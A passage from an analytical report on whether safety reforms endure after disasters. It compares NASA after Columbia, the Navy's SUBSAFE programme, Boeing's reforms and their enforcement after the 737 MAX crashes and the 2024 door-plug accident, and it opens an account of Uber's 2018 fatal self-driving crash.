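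The Shuttle flew again in July 2005. According to btw.media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 conditions. The fuel tank shed another large piece of foam on the July flight, and NASA paused flights and redesigned the tank again. The Shuttle then flew without another fatal accident until its retirement in 2011. At the earlier rate of two fatal accidents in 113 flights, the chance that all 22 flights after Columbia would return safely was about two in three, so the clean record is only weak evidence that the second round of reforms worked better.

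NASA also created the Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to give projects engineering advice from outside their own management. The center can supply the separate analysis that safety staff lacked during Columbia's flight. But managers can reject its advice, so it has less power than the authority the Board proposed, which would be able to stop a flight by withholding a required waiver.

Evidence on the centre's condition in 2025 and 2026 is limited. NASA's inspector general lists a human presence on the Moon among five key challenges in the *2026 Report on NASA's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (NASA OIG, 2026). NASA therefore again has an ambitious programme that could compete with safety work for money and time. Riddle (2026), in *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards*, reported that the Trump administration had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees,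 and that former members thought agencies such as NASA had become less accountable. This suggests that conditions for outside criticism have worsened. Neither these changes nor the centre's survival for more than two decades shows whether it has kept its staff, money and influence.

### How much did the design matter?

SUBSAFE's design is appealing, but the Navy also had an easier job than NASA in some respects. SUBSAFE deals only with flooding and recovery from it, while other Navy programmes handle fire, weapons and reactors. *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) described the same purpose on the 50th anniversary of Thresher's loss. NASA's safety staff had to consider everything that could go wrong with an experimental spacecraft. Auditors can also check a pipe joint against a standard far more easily than they can judge an unfamiliar pattern of falling foam.

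Caution also disrupted the Navy's work less than NASA's. The Navy could keep using a submarine while limiting its depth. If NASA grounded the Shuttle, work on the space station stopped too, because only the Shuttle could carry most of the remaining modules.

The Navy is its own customer. It orders the submarines, operates them and supplies their crews, and many of the designers and senior managers go along on sea trials. NASA had to satisfy outsiders as well. The White House wanted lower costs, and NASA's space station partners were waiting for the Shuttle to launch their modules.

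The difference in funding is less clear. The Board called SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures". Two months later, Sullivan told Congress that mandated downsizing was straining the programme's technical workforce, and that he worried about its ability to support and check submarine work in the near future. His command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had gained only 300 overall. As an admiral speaking to Congress, Sullivan had a reason to stress staff shortages, but his account makes it hard to explain SUBSAFE's survival by stable funding alone.

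Stable leadership doesn't fully explain the difference between the two cases either, because a long-serving leader protects a reform only if they want to keep it. The director of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme serves at least eight years, which the Board counted as a strength. But Daniel Goldin ran NASA for more than nine years, longer than anyone before him, and oversaw most of the cuts.

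An independent authority in the rocket business would be a better test of the design. The Board described one, the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that verifies US Air Force launches but is not responsible for their cost or schedule. Rockets launched under this system failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. Commercial companies may have flown more new and untried rockets, which could explain some of the gap, but the comparison still suggests that independent checking can work outside submarine programmes.

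The Navy's programme decayed in the 1980s, even though it still had the advantages of the same customer and a narrow aim. In 1984, about 20 years after SUBSAFE began, the command responsible for submarines ordered a full review of the programme. The next year it set up the independent safety and quality assurance office, whose audits found discrepancies. Several components had also failed. A group of senior experts then found, as Sullivan put it, "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and staff who had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. NASA received similar warnings in the 1990s, but the Navy found its problem through its own audits and acted before it lost a certified submarine.

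## Boeing's internal reforms after the 737 MAX crashes

The fullest accounts of what happened to Boeing's reforms come from outside the company, from an expert panel that Congress ordered and the investigators of a later accident. The Navy, by contrast, found through its own audits that SUBSAFE was weakening.

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, faulty sensor data set off MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down, while the pilots faced several confusing warnings at once. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, according to Insurance Journal (2021). Prosecutors pursued Boeing over what its employees had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS.

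### What Boeing changed

From April to August 2019, a temporary committee of Boeing's board reviewed how the company designed its aircraft. The board adopted its recommendations, and Boeing made further changes over the next three years. FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, lists them by year. The main ones were:

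- In 2019 the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the safety of Boeing's products from design to maintenance, and made safety experience one of its criteria for choosing directors.
- In 2019 Boeing put all its engineers in a single reporting line under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also created a product safety organisation whose leader reports to both the chief engineer and the board's safety committee.
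- In 2019 it opened Speak Up, an online portal where employees can report concerns confidentially.
- In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer.
- It promised a company-wide SMS in 2019. The FAA accepted the system for Boeing's commercial aircraft business in December 2020, and it began operating in June 2021.

Boeing's safety officer is one level lower than the Rogers Commission wanted NASA's safety chief to be. Boeing partly made up for this by giving its product safety leader access to the board.

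The board also tied a small part of executives' pay to safety. In 2022, product safety accounted for 5 of the 116 percentage points in the annual bonus award, or about 4 per cent.

### An old promise

Boeing had already promised a safety management system (SMS) in December 2015, almost three years before the first crash. That month it paid $12 million to settle two FAA enforcement cases and 11 other matters, which included production quality problems and failures to carry out corrective actions for them, according to AIN's *Boeing, FAA Reach Settlement on Regulatory Compliance Issues* (2015). Boeing pledged to apply its SMS plan "throughout the company's activities". Boeing (2015) said that it had already made or was making many of the improvements in the agreement.

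When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 about a possible rule on safety management systems (SMS), Boeing replied that it embraced the principles but expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance to be small. Its main concern was that a rule might disrupt safety systems that already worked. In 2023, Boeing employees similarly told the expert panel that the SMS was not supposed to disturb the older safety programmes.

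The Philadelphia Inquirer (2015) reported that the 2015 agreement would run for five years and allow up to $24 million in further penalties if Boeing broke it. The FAA (2021) announced that Boeing would pay $5.4 million of this because it had missed some of its improvement targets and some managers had not given enough priority to compliance.

The Air Current, an aviation news service, called the safety management system (SMS) the centrepiece of Boeing's reforms after the crashes, but noted that the company had already pledged one in a 2015 settlement. Anyone who read only the 2019 announcement could have mistaken this overdue work for a new commitment. Still, the crashes seem to have sped up the work. The FAA accepted the system about 15 months after the 2019 announcement, which had not happened in the first four years of the settlement.

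### What the expert panel found

Congress ordered the review in a 2020 law on aircraft certification. The 24 panel members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and manufacturers, and worked from March 2023 to February 2024. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys run by Boeing and two of its unions. They also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA staff ranging from line workers to a Boeing director. They paid particular attention to delegated authority, under which some Boeing employees approve work on the FAA's behalf. The review produced 27 findings and 53 recommendations, most of them for Boeing.

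The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Boeing's safety management system (SMS) documents followed the international standard, but many employees could not explain the system's purpose or their role in it. Boeing kept changing the documents, and it described the changes made to the main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023 only as a "Major Rewrite".

Employees also feared retaliation. Many doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their manager. But managers didn't consistently enter those reports in the SMS, so the company could not track them. A manager who set someone's pay might also investigate that person's report. Boeing had reorganised the unit that does delegated work, aiming to protect its members from pressure. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but company managers could still influence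 members' salaries and their ranking for layoffs.

Boeing had little evidence that its reforms were working. It tracked how many employees completed SMS training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. Few employees knew about its dashboard of safety indicators, and the panel could not tell which indicators belonged to the SMS and which to the older programmes. The panel asked for measures of whether the changes to the delegated unit had worked, but Boeing did not provide any. Employees in every discipline doubted that the SMS would last.

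Three panel members testified to the US Senate in April 2024 (Senator Maria Cantwell, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*, 2024). Tracy Dillinger, who manages safety culture at NASA, said that in one survey 95 per cent of respondents did not know who Boeing's safety chief was. Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer at MIT whose sister died in one of the MAX crashes, said that workers could name production targets but not a safety measure they were working towards.

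The panel also praised a programme that trains volunteers to explain the SMS to their own teams, and thought the yearly SMS training had become more useful. Boeing responded that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, but that there was "more work to do". Najmedin Meshkati, a panel member and engineering professor, told The Air Current that the depth of the panel's analysis was unprecedented.

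The evidence that these problems existed is stronger than the evidence of how common they were, because the panel relied mainly on interviews and gave few counts. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel had signed confidentiality agreements that kept Boeing's internal documents out of its report, so outsiders can't check the panel's reading of them.

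### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a three-month-old Boeing 737-9 flown by Alaska Airlines lost a door plug about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel, in this case roughly 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, that fills an unused exit opening in the fuselage. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the cause to four bolts that were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

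In September 2023, at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, a supplier's mechanics had to replace five faulty rivets beside the door plug. To give them access, Boeing staff had to take out the plug's bolts and open it. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this work, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and called for an inspection. On 17 September, a note in the factory's tracking system reminded staff to write the record first.

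Someone opened the plug by the next morning without recording it. The only member of the 24-person door team who had experience opening plugs was on leave. On the evening of 19 September someone closed the plug, although nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph from that evening shows no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day an inspector signed off the rivet job without looking at the aircraft, after checking that the paperwork was complete. The paperwork did not show that the plug had been opened. Investigators never established who had opened or closed it.

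The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. Four of the five door workers it interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors, and none of the four had ever opened a door plug. New workers learned by following a colleague, and Boeing kept no list of the tasks they had to master. The instruction on removal records was more than 50 pages long, and more of it covered exceptions than when to write a record.

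Boeing had known about problems with the instruction for at least ten years. It revised the document 11 times between 2013 and 2023 and sent staff 12 alerts about it from 2020 to 2023. Employees filed 35 reports about the instruction through the Speak Up portal between January 2019 and April 2024. The reports suggest that at least some employees were willing to use the portal and that it brought the right problem to Boeing's attention. But Boeing's corrective actions, which the FAA had accepted, didn't solve the problem. The FAA had also complained in 2015 that Boeing failed to correct known production problems.

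Boeing's safety management system also did not solve the problem with part removals in time. The company had started assessing the risk in June 2023, three months before workers opened the door plug, and had not finished when the aircraft left the factory. The NTSB called the system immature and concluded that it had not identified the risk proactively, because Boeing had started the assessment in response to earlier lapses.

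NTSB investigators also asked 15 people, from Boeing and a supplier's contractors at Renton, what an SMS was, and none could explain it. The NTSB did not choose them at random, so the result is only a rough guide to the whole workforce. In a random sample, it would make it unlikely that more than about one in five workers could explain an SMS. The result agrees with what the panel heard in its much larger set of interviews.

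The accident is a fair test of the SMS, because Boeing had promised to apply it throughout the company. It is also a test of the board's safety committee, whose duties include production, although the NTSB did not examine what the committee knew. The accident does not test several other reforms, such as the single reporting line for engineers, because they dealt mainly with how Boeing designs aircraft and nobody found that the plug's design had caused the accident.

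### Reforms that decayed and reforms that never arrived

The door-plug accident does not show that Boeing's SMS had decayed, because the system had never been fully in use on the 737 production line. It was operating at company level and in Boeing's main business units and functions, and Boeing aimed to finish extending it to the line in 2025. When workers opened the plug, nearly eight years after the 2015 pledge, the reform had hardly begun in the daily work at Renton.

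Boeing's work on human factors, the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it, is a better example of decay. In the panel's view, it was the "gold standard" around 1980, when Boeing was developing the 757 and 767 and its specialists worked in Seattle alongside pilots and engineers. Boeing then reorganised, cut staff, scattered the specialists and moved its headquarters away from Seattle, and their influence declined. Their expertise could have helped with the confusing warnings in the MAX cockpit. By 2024 Boeing was trying to rebuild it.

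The removal procedure is harder to classify. Boeing's records show 62 openings or removals of door plugs on 28 aircraft since 2018, each with the required paperwork, so some workers did follow the rule. But the count leaves out any unrecorded openings, and auditors kept finding unrecorded removals of other parts. There is no good evidence that compliance was once high and then fell.

Boeing also changed the wording of its safety promise, from "we make safety our top priority" in its April 2022 policy to "safety is our foundation" in August 2023. The change may have made no difference in practice, but the new wording is harder to hold Boeing to. When safety conflicted with the schedule, the old promise could be checked by seeing which one managers chose, and it is difficult to think of a similar check for the new one.

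Boeing may be able to revive a lapsed practice just by restoring its staff and budget. At Renton, however, supervisors had to learn a system they had never used while the factory was raising output with many inexperienced workers.

### Two new chief executives and heavy losses

Boeing's board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive during both crashes, in December 2019. David Calhoun took over in January 2020, and Kelly Ortberg replaced him in August 2024. Boeing lost about $12 billion in 2020 and about the same amount in 2024.

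The main safety bodies survived the change of chief executive in 2020, but this is weak evidence that they last, because the new chief executive, Calhoun, had been on the board that created them and had become its chairman in 2019. His successor, Ortberg, came from outside the company, but the FAA was already demanding improvements when he arrived, so he would have found it very hard to abolish a safety body.

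In 2022, under Calhoun, the board's safety committee was advising on executives' safety targets. Little public evidence shows how often it has changed a decision under him or his successor, Ortberg. The post of chief aerospace safety officer has outlasted Calhoun. A November 2026 report in German from airliners.de, *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*, names Don Ruhmann in the role. Boeing issued a policy letter on its safety management system in March 2025, during Ortberg's first year, and federal law will require a working system from May 2027, whoever runs the company.

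One of the reorganisations had only partly taken hold by 2024. In 2021 Boeing moved the unit that does delegated work away from the design engineers and business units to make it more independent. The panel found that some of the unit's engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, a case of decoupling between formal structure and practice. The written procedures the panel reviewed also described the old structure.

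The financial trouble did more visible damage to the workforce than to any of these bodies. Before 2018, Boeing built about 52 of its 737s a month. After the crashes it cut production and stopped replacing people who left. During the pandemic it built fewer than 10 a month and lost more workers, particularly those old enough to retire. In 2022 it began hiring quickly to raise output, and many of the recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told investigators that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over the previous decade from about half to 25 to 30 per cent.

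The NTSB found that Boeing had not assessed the risks of relying on less experienced workers. A company with a mature safety management system (SMS) would be expected to assess them, because an SMS is meant to identify hazards such as a large change in the workforce. The loss of experienced workers also made every other reform harder to carry out, since Boeing relied on them to train new ones.

### The 2024 quality plan

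After the door-plug accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and required it to submit a plan for fixing its quality and safety problems. The plan has six main measures, which NTSB describes as follows:

| Measure | What Boeing tracks |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | The share of staff on commercial aircraft programmes who are proficient |
| Notice-of-escape rework | Hours spent in final assembly fixing defects that arrived with parts from suppliers or Boeing's own fabrication sites |
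| Supplier shortages | Shortages of parts from the same sources |
| Rework per aircraft | Total hours of rework in final assembly |
| Travelled work | Jobs still unfinished when the aircraft leaves final assembly |
| Ticketing performance | Average number of escapes (defects that got past quality control) per ticketed item |

Boeing was already collecting these figures before the accident. Afterward, it worked with the FAA to focus them more on risk and less on production, and set criteria for each that would trigger action through the SMS. Boeing says the figures have helped it direct its risk assessments to the areas that need them most.

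The measures fit the accident reasonably well. Workers opened the plug for rework on rivets, which dragged on while the aircraft moved down the line. But the figures depend on what people record. Opening a plug without recording its removal might not have affected any of them, and rework hours could fall because there were fewer defects or because inspectors found fewer. To tell which, Boeing would also need to check finished aircraft regularly against their paperwork.

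Boeing also changed how it builds the 737. Under a process called "move ready", a plane can't move to the next position on the line with critical work unfinished unless staff have assessed the risk and agreed how to control it. The company added inspections at nine points in the build. New members of the 737 door team now have to watch each task, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. Only staff who have taken extra training can start a removal record. This should improve the records, though it could tempt an untrained worker in a hurry to skip the record.

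Boeing and the supplier that designed the plug also developed extra retaining devices that would stop workers from fitting the cabin wall over an unsecured plug. Of all these changes, this one depends least on people remembering the accident. Boeing expected to begin fitting the devices to new aircraft in 2026, once they were certified.

NTSB members disagreed somewhat about how much credit Boeing deserved. Michael Graham counted at least 20 actions by Boeing and thought the company was focused on improving its safety culture. J. Todd Inman believed Boeing truly wanted a better safety management system but noted that it had been working on one for more than ten years. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said Ortberg had made many safety improvements but more was needed, OPB (2025) reported.

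Public reporting in 2026 covers Boeing's intentions and finances more than the six measures. In a 2026 Aviation Week interview, *Why Boeing’s CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'*, Ortberg argued that the company's financial and cultural turnaround was gaining speed. Tully (2026), in *Como o novo CEO da Boeing tirou empresa da crise de acidentes*, credited Ortberg with operational discipline and a focus on engineering. A chief executive's confidence and a better financial position are not evidence that the amount of rework or the number of unfinished jobs has fallen.

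Boeing also shows signs of the pressures that weakened earlier reforms. By September 2026, it had restricted hiring and travel while its unionised engineers prepared to vote on a contract (Johnsson, 2026, *Boeing tightens its belt as crucial SPEEA contract vote looms*). These restrictions don't mean that Boeing has cut safety staff. In November, its safety chief said the company had to stay close to factory workers to keep hearing difficult safety information as output increased (Reuters, 2026, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*). That is a sensible response to the panel's findings, but it only says what Boeing needs to do.

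An independent survey of Boeing's workers would be more useful. The NTSB had planned one for October 2024, but Boeing's machinists began a seven-week strike two weeks before it was due to start. In December the NTSB cancelled the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions at the factory when the Alaska aircraft was built. It instead recommended that the FAA appoint an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture. If the FAA does so, the new panel could compare its results with the seven surveys that the expert panel analysed, though those came from Boeing and its unions.

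## Prosecutors and the FAA as enforcers of Boeing's promises

The Justice Department and the FAA could each punish Boeing for breaking the promises it made after the crashes. The Justice Department held a suspended criminal charge against the company from January 2021. The FAA controls whether each new aircraft may fly, and since 2024 it has also limited how many 737 MAXs Boeing can build.

### Three years under a suspended charge

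On 7 January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to suspend the charge. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had given misleading information about when MCAS could activate to the FAA staff who set training requirements. For three years Boeing had to maintain a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, and report on the programme at least every three months.

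Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines, minus whatever Boeing had already paid them for the grounding, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The remaining $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, which by itself only cancelled out what Boeing estimated it had saved because MAX pilots did not have to train in a simulator.

Prosecutors decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor. They reasoned that the deception was not widespread, that senior managers had not helped with it, and that other employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change to MCAS. They also gave Boeing credit for its reforms, including the board's safety committee and the single reporting line for engineers, which were too new for anyone to know how well they worked. In January 2023, prosecutors and Boeing both opposed a request by victims' families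 for a court-appointed monitor.

### The accident two days before the deadline

The door plug came off the Alaska Airlines flight on 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended. Prosecutors then had another six months to decide whether Boeing had breached the agreement. If they found no breach, they had to ask the court to dismiss the charge permanently. Prosecutors declared a breach on 14 May, less than eight weeks before the deadline, according to the Justice Department's case history, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

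Prosecutors accepted that Boeing had improved. It had appointed its first company-wide chief compliance officer in 2020 and written new rules for communicating with regulators. But they concluded that it had not extended its anti-fraud programme far enough into its factories. They set out their evidence in an attachment to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025):

- Between 2021 and 2023, several of Boeing's own risk assessments warned that work done out of sequence could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives still put moving aircraft through the factory first, and the compliance staff took no part in the assessments.
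- Throughout the term, Boeing received numerous reports of workers breaking its rules on recording removed parts.
- It also received hundreds of reports about "stamping", the step in which mechanics and inspectors confirm that they have finished a job correctly. In April 2024 Boeing disclosed that employees at its 787 factory in South Carolina had falsely stamped work as complete.

Most of this happened while Boeing was reporting to prosecutors every three months. Either Boeing left it out of the reports or prosecutors did not treat it as a breach until after the accident. A monitor might have warned of it earlier, although one looking for fraud would not necessarily have studied how mechanics record the removal of a part.

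Boeing disputed the finding. WLF (2025), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argued that the accident seemed to have motivated the department's response as much as any material breach had. The wording of the 2021 agreement gives this objection some support, because it called for Boeing to focus its review of internal controls on dealings with regulators and airlines. Prosecutors answered that factory records are part of those dealings. Before Boeing delivers a MAX to an American customer, an employee relies on the build records to certify to the FAA that the aircraft is airworthy, so a false record can become a false statement to the regulator. That reasoning is sound, but it applied equally in 2022, before the accident.

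Supervision that ends on a fixed date can miss mistakes that come to light later. The bolts went missing in September 2023, well within the term, but the defect became public only when the plug came off. If the plug had held until August 2024, prosecutors would probably have asked the court to dismiss the charge by then, even though Boeing had made the same mistake.

### From a monitor to a consultant

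In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The main terms, listed in Radical Compliance's *A Look at Boeing’s Plea Agreement*, included three years of probation and, for the first time, an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December. In the *Order* from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he called independent monitoring of Boeing's compliance programme a priority but objected, among other things, that the deal required the parties to consider race when hiring the monitor. The next deal did not include a monitor.

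| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Suspended | Guilty plea | Dropped |
| Length | Three years | Three years | Two years |
| Outside checker | None | Independent monitor | Compliance consultant |
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Minimum spending on compliance, quality and safety | None set | $455 million | $455 million |
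| What happened | Prosecutors declared a breach | The judge rejected it | Runs until at least May 2027, unless prosecutors end it early |

Fortune (2025) noted that the last deal lets Boeing choose its own consultant. Prosecutors must approve the choice, but they may consider only the candidate's expertise and independence from the company. The consultant must send prosecutors at least two reports and tell them about any suspected crime.

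The consultant's role is weak in other ways. The consultant may not review the substance of Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions. For example, the consultant could find that the anti-fraud programme now covers removal records, but could not assess whether the factory was moving aircraft down the line too fast. Boeing can reject any recommendation if it gives prosecutors its reasons, and the reports stay confidential unless the parties agree otherwise or prosecutors decide disclosure would help their work. The spending requirement is also looser than it looks, because it counts money Boeing has spent since July 2024, ten months before the parties signed.

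Prosecutors justified the lighter terms by pointing to improvements in Boeing's compliance programme and to the FAA's commitment to continue its enhanced oversight. They therefore relied partly on another agency to oversee the company, in line with the Justice Department's 2025 policy on monitors.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 but criticised the new agreement in his ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025). Refusing would have achieved little, because the agreement barred prosecutors from pursuing the case even if he denied their request to dismiss the charge.

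The families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit's ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already released prosecutors from it, and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The judges did not consider whether either agreement provided enough supervision of Boeing. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. Two weeks after the ruling, the families asked the full court to review it, arguing that it gives corporate defendants a loophole (Chiem (2026), in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

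### What Congress required, and what it eased

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, eleven days before the first agreement with prosecutors. It still lets manufacturers' employees make decisions on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA must now approve each of these employees and provide them with FAA advisers. Managers face penalties if they interfere with this work, although the expert panel found in 2024 that they could still influence these employees' pay. Before the FAA can delegate approval of certain critical systems, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, the kind of assumptions MCAS had depended on.

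Congress eased one requirement almost as soon as it took effect. The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots see which warning is most urgent. Boeing had not yet obtained certification for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which lacked one. In late December 2022 Congress exempted both, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to them and to MAX aircraft already in service. Boeing's supporters had argued that pilots who switch between MAX models are safer with similar cockpits. Critics saw the exemption as a concession to a company that had missed a deadline.

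Congress accepted a weaker safeguard than it first demanded, but Boeing still had to provide one. Before certifying the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA required changes to the plane's flight-control software and crew-alerting system to address the law and earlier NTSB recommendations (FAA, 2026).

The law also directed the FAA to require manufacturers to have safety management systems. The FAA issued that rule in 2024, and Boeing has until 28 May 2027 to comply, more than six years after Congress ordered the rule. The requirement has no end date, unlike the deals with prosecutors. The prosecutors' supervision could end as early as 29 May 2027, one day after the deadline, so they may never see how Boeing behaves once the rule fully applies.

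### The production cap and the airworthiness certificates

The FAA can also put pressure on Boeing more directly, by limiting its output or by refusing to let the company issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate and are the last step in production. It has used both measures, then gradually relaxed them.

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Takes over all airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
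| 2022 | Takes over those for the 787, because of production quality problems |
| Early 2024 | Caps 737 MAX production at 38 a month after the door-plug accident |
| May 2025 | Renews Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years from 1 June |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue some MAX and 787 certificates, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Raises the cap to 42 a month |
| May 2026 | Backs an increase to 47 a month |
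| July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft |

The cap has an advantage over the agreements with prosecutors because it has no expiry date. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could build and sell more aircraft, instead of waiting for the cap to end. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported that inspectors reviewed Boeing's production lines extensively before the cap rose to 42. Before the final review for 47, Boeing tested its production system at that rate, according to AviationPros. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said all the key performance indicators had been "very positive" (*Boeing's 737 'off and rolling' toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026)).

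Boeing had permission to build 47 aircraft a month, but output was taking longer than expected to settle at that rate because wing production had lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. In October 2026 Boeing was aiming for 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*), the rate at which it was building 737s when regulators grounded the MAX in 2019.

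Part of that increase depends on a new 737 line in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that the FAA had added the line to Boeing's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production.

### Earned trust or fading attention?

The best evidence that Boeing earned back some trust comes from the months when it and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. FAA (2026) reported that their findings about production quality were comparable over eight months. This was a sensible test because the aircraft came from the same factories, so if Boeing's staff had been more lenient, the FAA should have found more problems in its weeks.

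But the FAA announced the result without giving the numbers of defects. Similar findings could also mean that both sides were missing the same defects. The FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate since 2019, so it, rather than Boeing, certified the Alaska aircraft that left the factory without its bolts. A final check that relies on build records is unlikely to catch unrecorded work, whether the FAA or Boeing does the check.

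This also weakens the case against giving the power back. When the FAA began sharing the task, FAA (2025) argued that its inspectors would have more time to observe critical assembly work and check whether employees could report problems without retribution. The bolts went missing during assembly, so this is probably a better use of inspectors' time than a final check. If the inspectors have moved to this work, the FAA has redirected its attention rather than reduced it. The FAA could show whether they have by publishing the hours they spent on the factory floor before and after July 2026.

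Some evidence fits the less favourable reading. The cap stayed at 38 for about 21 months, and then the FAA approved two increases in just over seven months. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, as saying that the goal was to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process", not to soften the requirements. Collaboration may encourage Boeing to share bad news sooner, but it may also make it harder for the FAA to refuse the next increase.

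*Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) reports that Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's commercial aircraft business, said the company now uses its safety management system and a safety risk assessment to judge when it is ready to raise its production rate. More convincing evidence would be a case where the system held production back even though Boeing had enough parts and workers. The slow wing production is not such a case, because Boeing did not have the wings.

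On balance, the FAA seems to have relaxed its controls more because Boeing had earned it than out of neglect. It eased them in stages, tested one of them before giving it up, and was still auditing the Everett line in November 2026. The prosecutors' retreat is harder to explain by Boeing's progress alone. In July 2024 they wanted a guilty plea and three years under a monitor, but ten months later they accepted a consultant and no conviction. They cited "meaningful improvements" but published no measurements of them. During those ten months, a new administration had taken office and the Justice Department had adopted a policy that discouraged monitors.

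Boeing's renewed delegated authority runs until the end of May 2028. By then the company hopes to be building 737s at its old rate, and the prosecutors' oversight may have ended a year earlier. The FAA will have to decide whether to renew that authority, and for how long, with the threat of a criminal case putting much less pressure on Boeing.

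## Uber: a reformed self-driving unit that was sold

After a fatal crash, Uber rebuilt the safety practices of its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, with much less outside supervision than Boeing had. No federal agency had to approve the unit's test cars. The NTSB investigated the crash, but it can only recommend reforms, not order them. In December 2020, less than three years after the crash, Uber announced that it was selling the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company.

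### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could make the crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television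 show, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In simulations of 20 ways Herzberg might have moved, the Volvo's automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

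The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. It also blamed the unit's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations assessed those risks and also ran the tests.

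Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after fitting the cars with a tablet that made recording simpler. Uber told investigators that this allowed it to run more test vehicles. In exchange, it gave up a safeguard, since there was no longer a colleague in the car to notice if the driver was using a phone.

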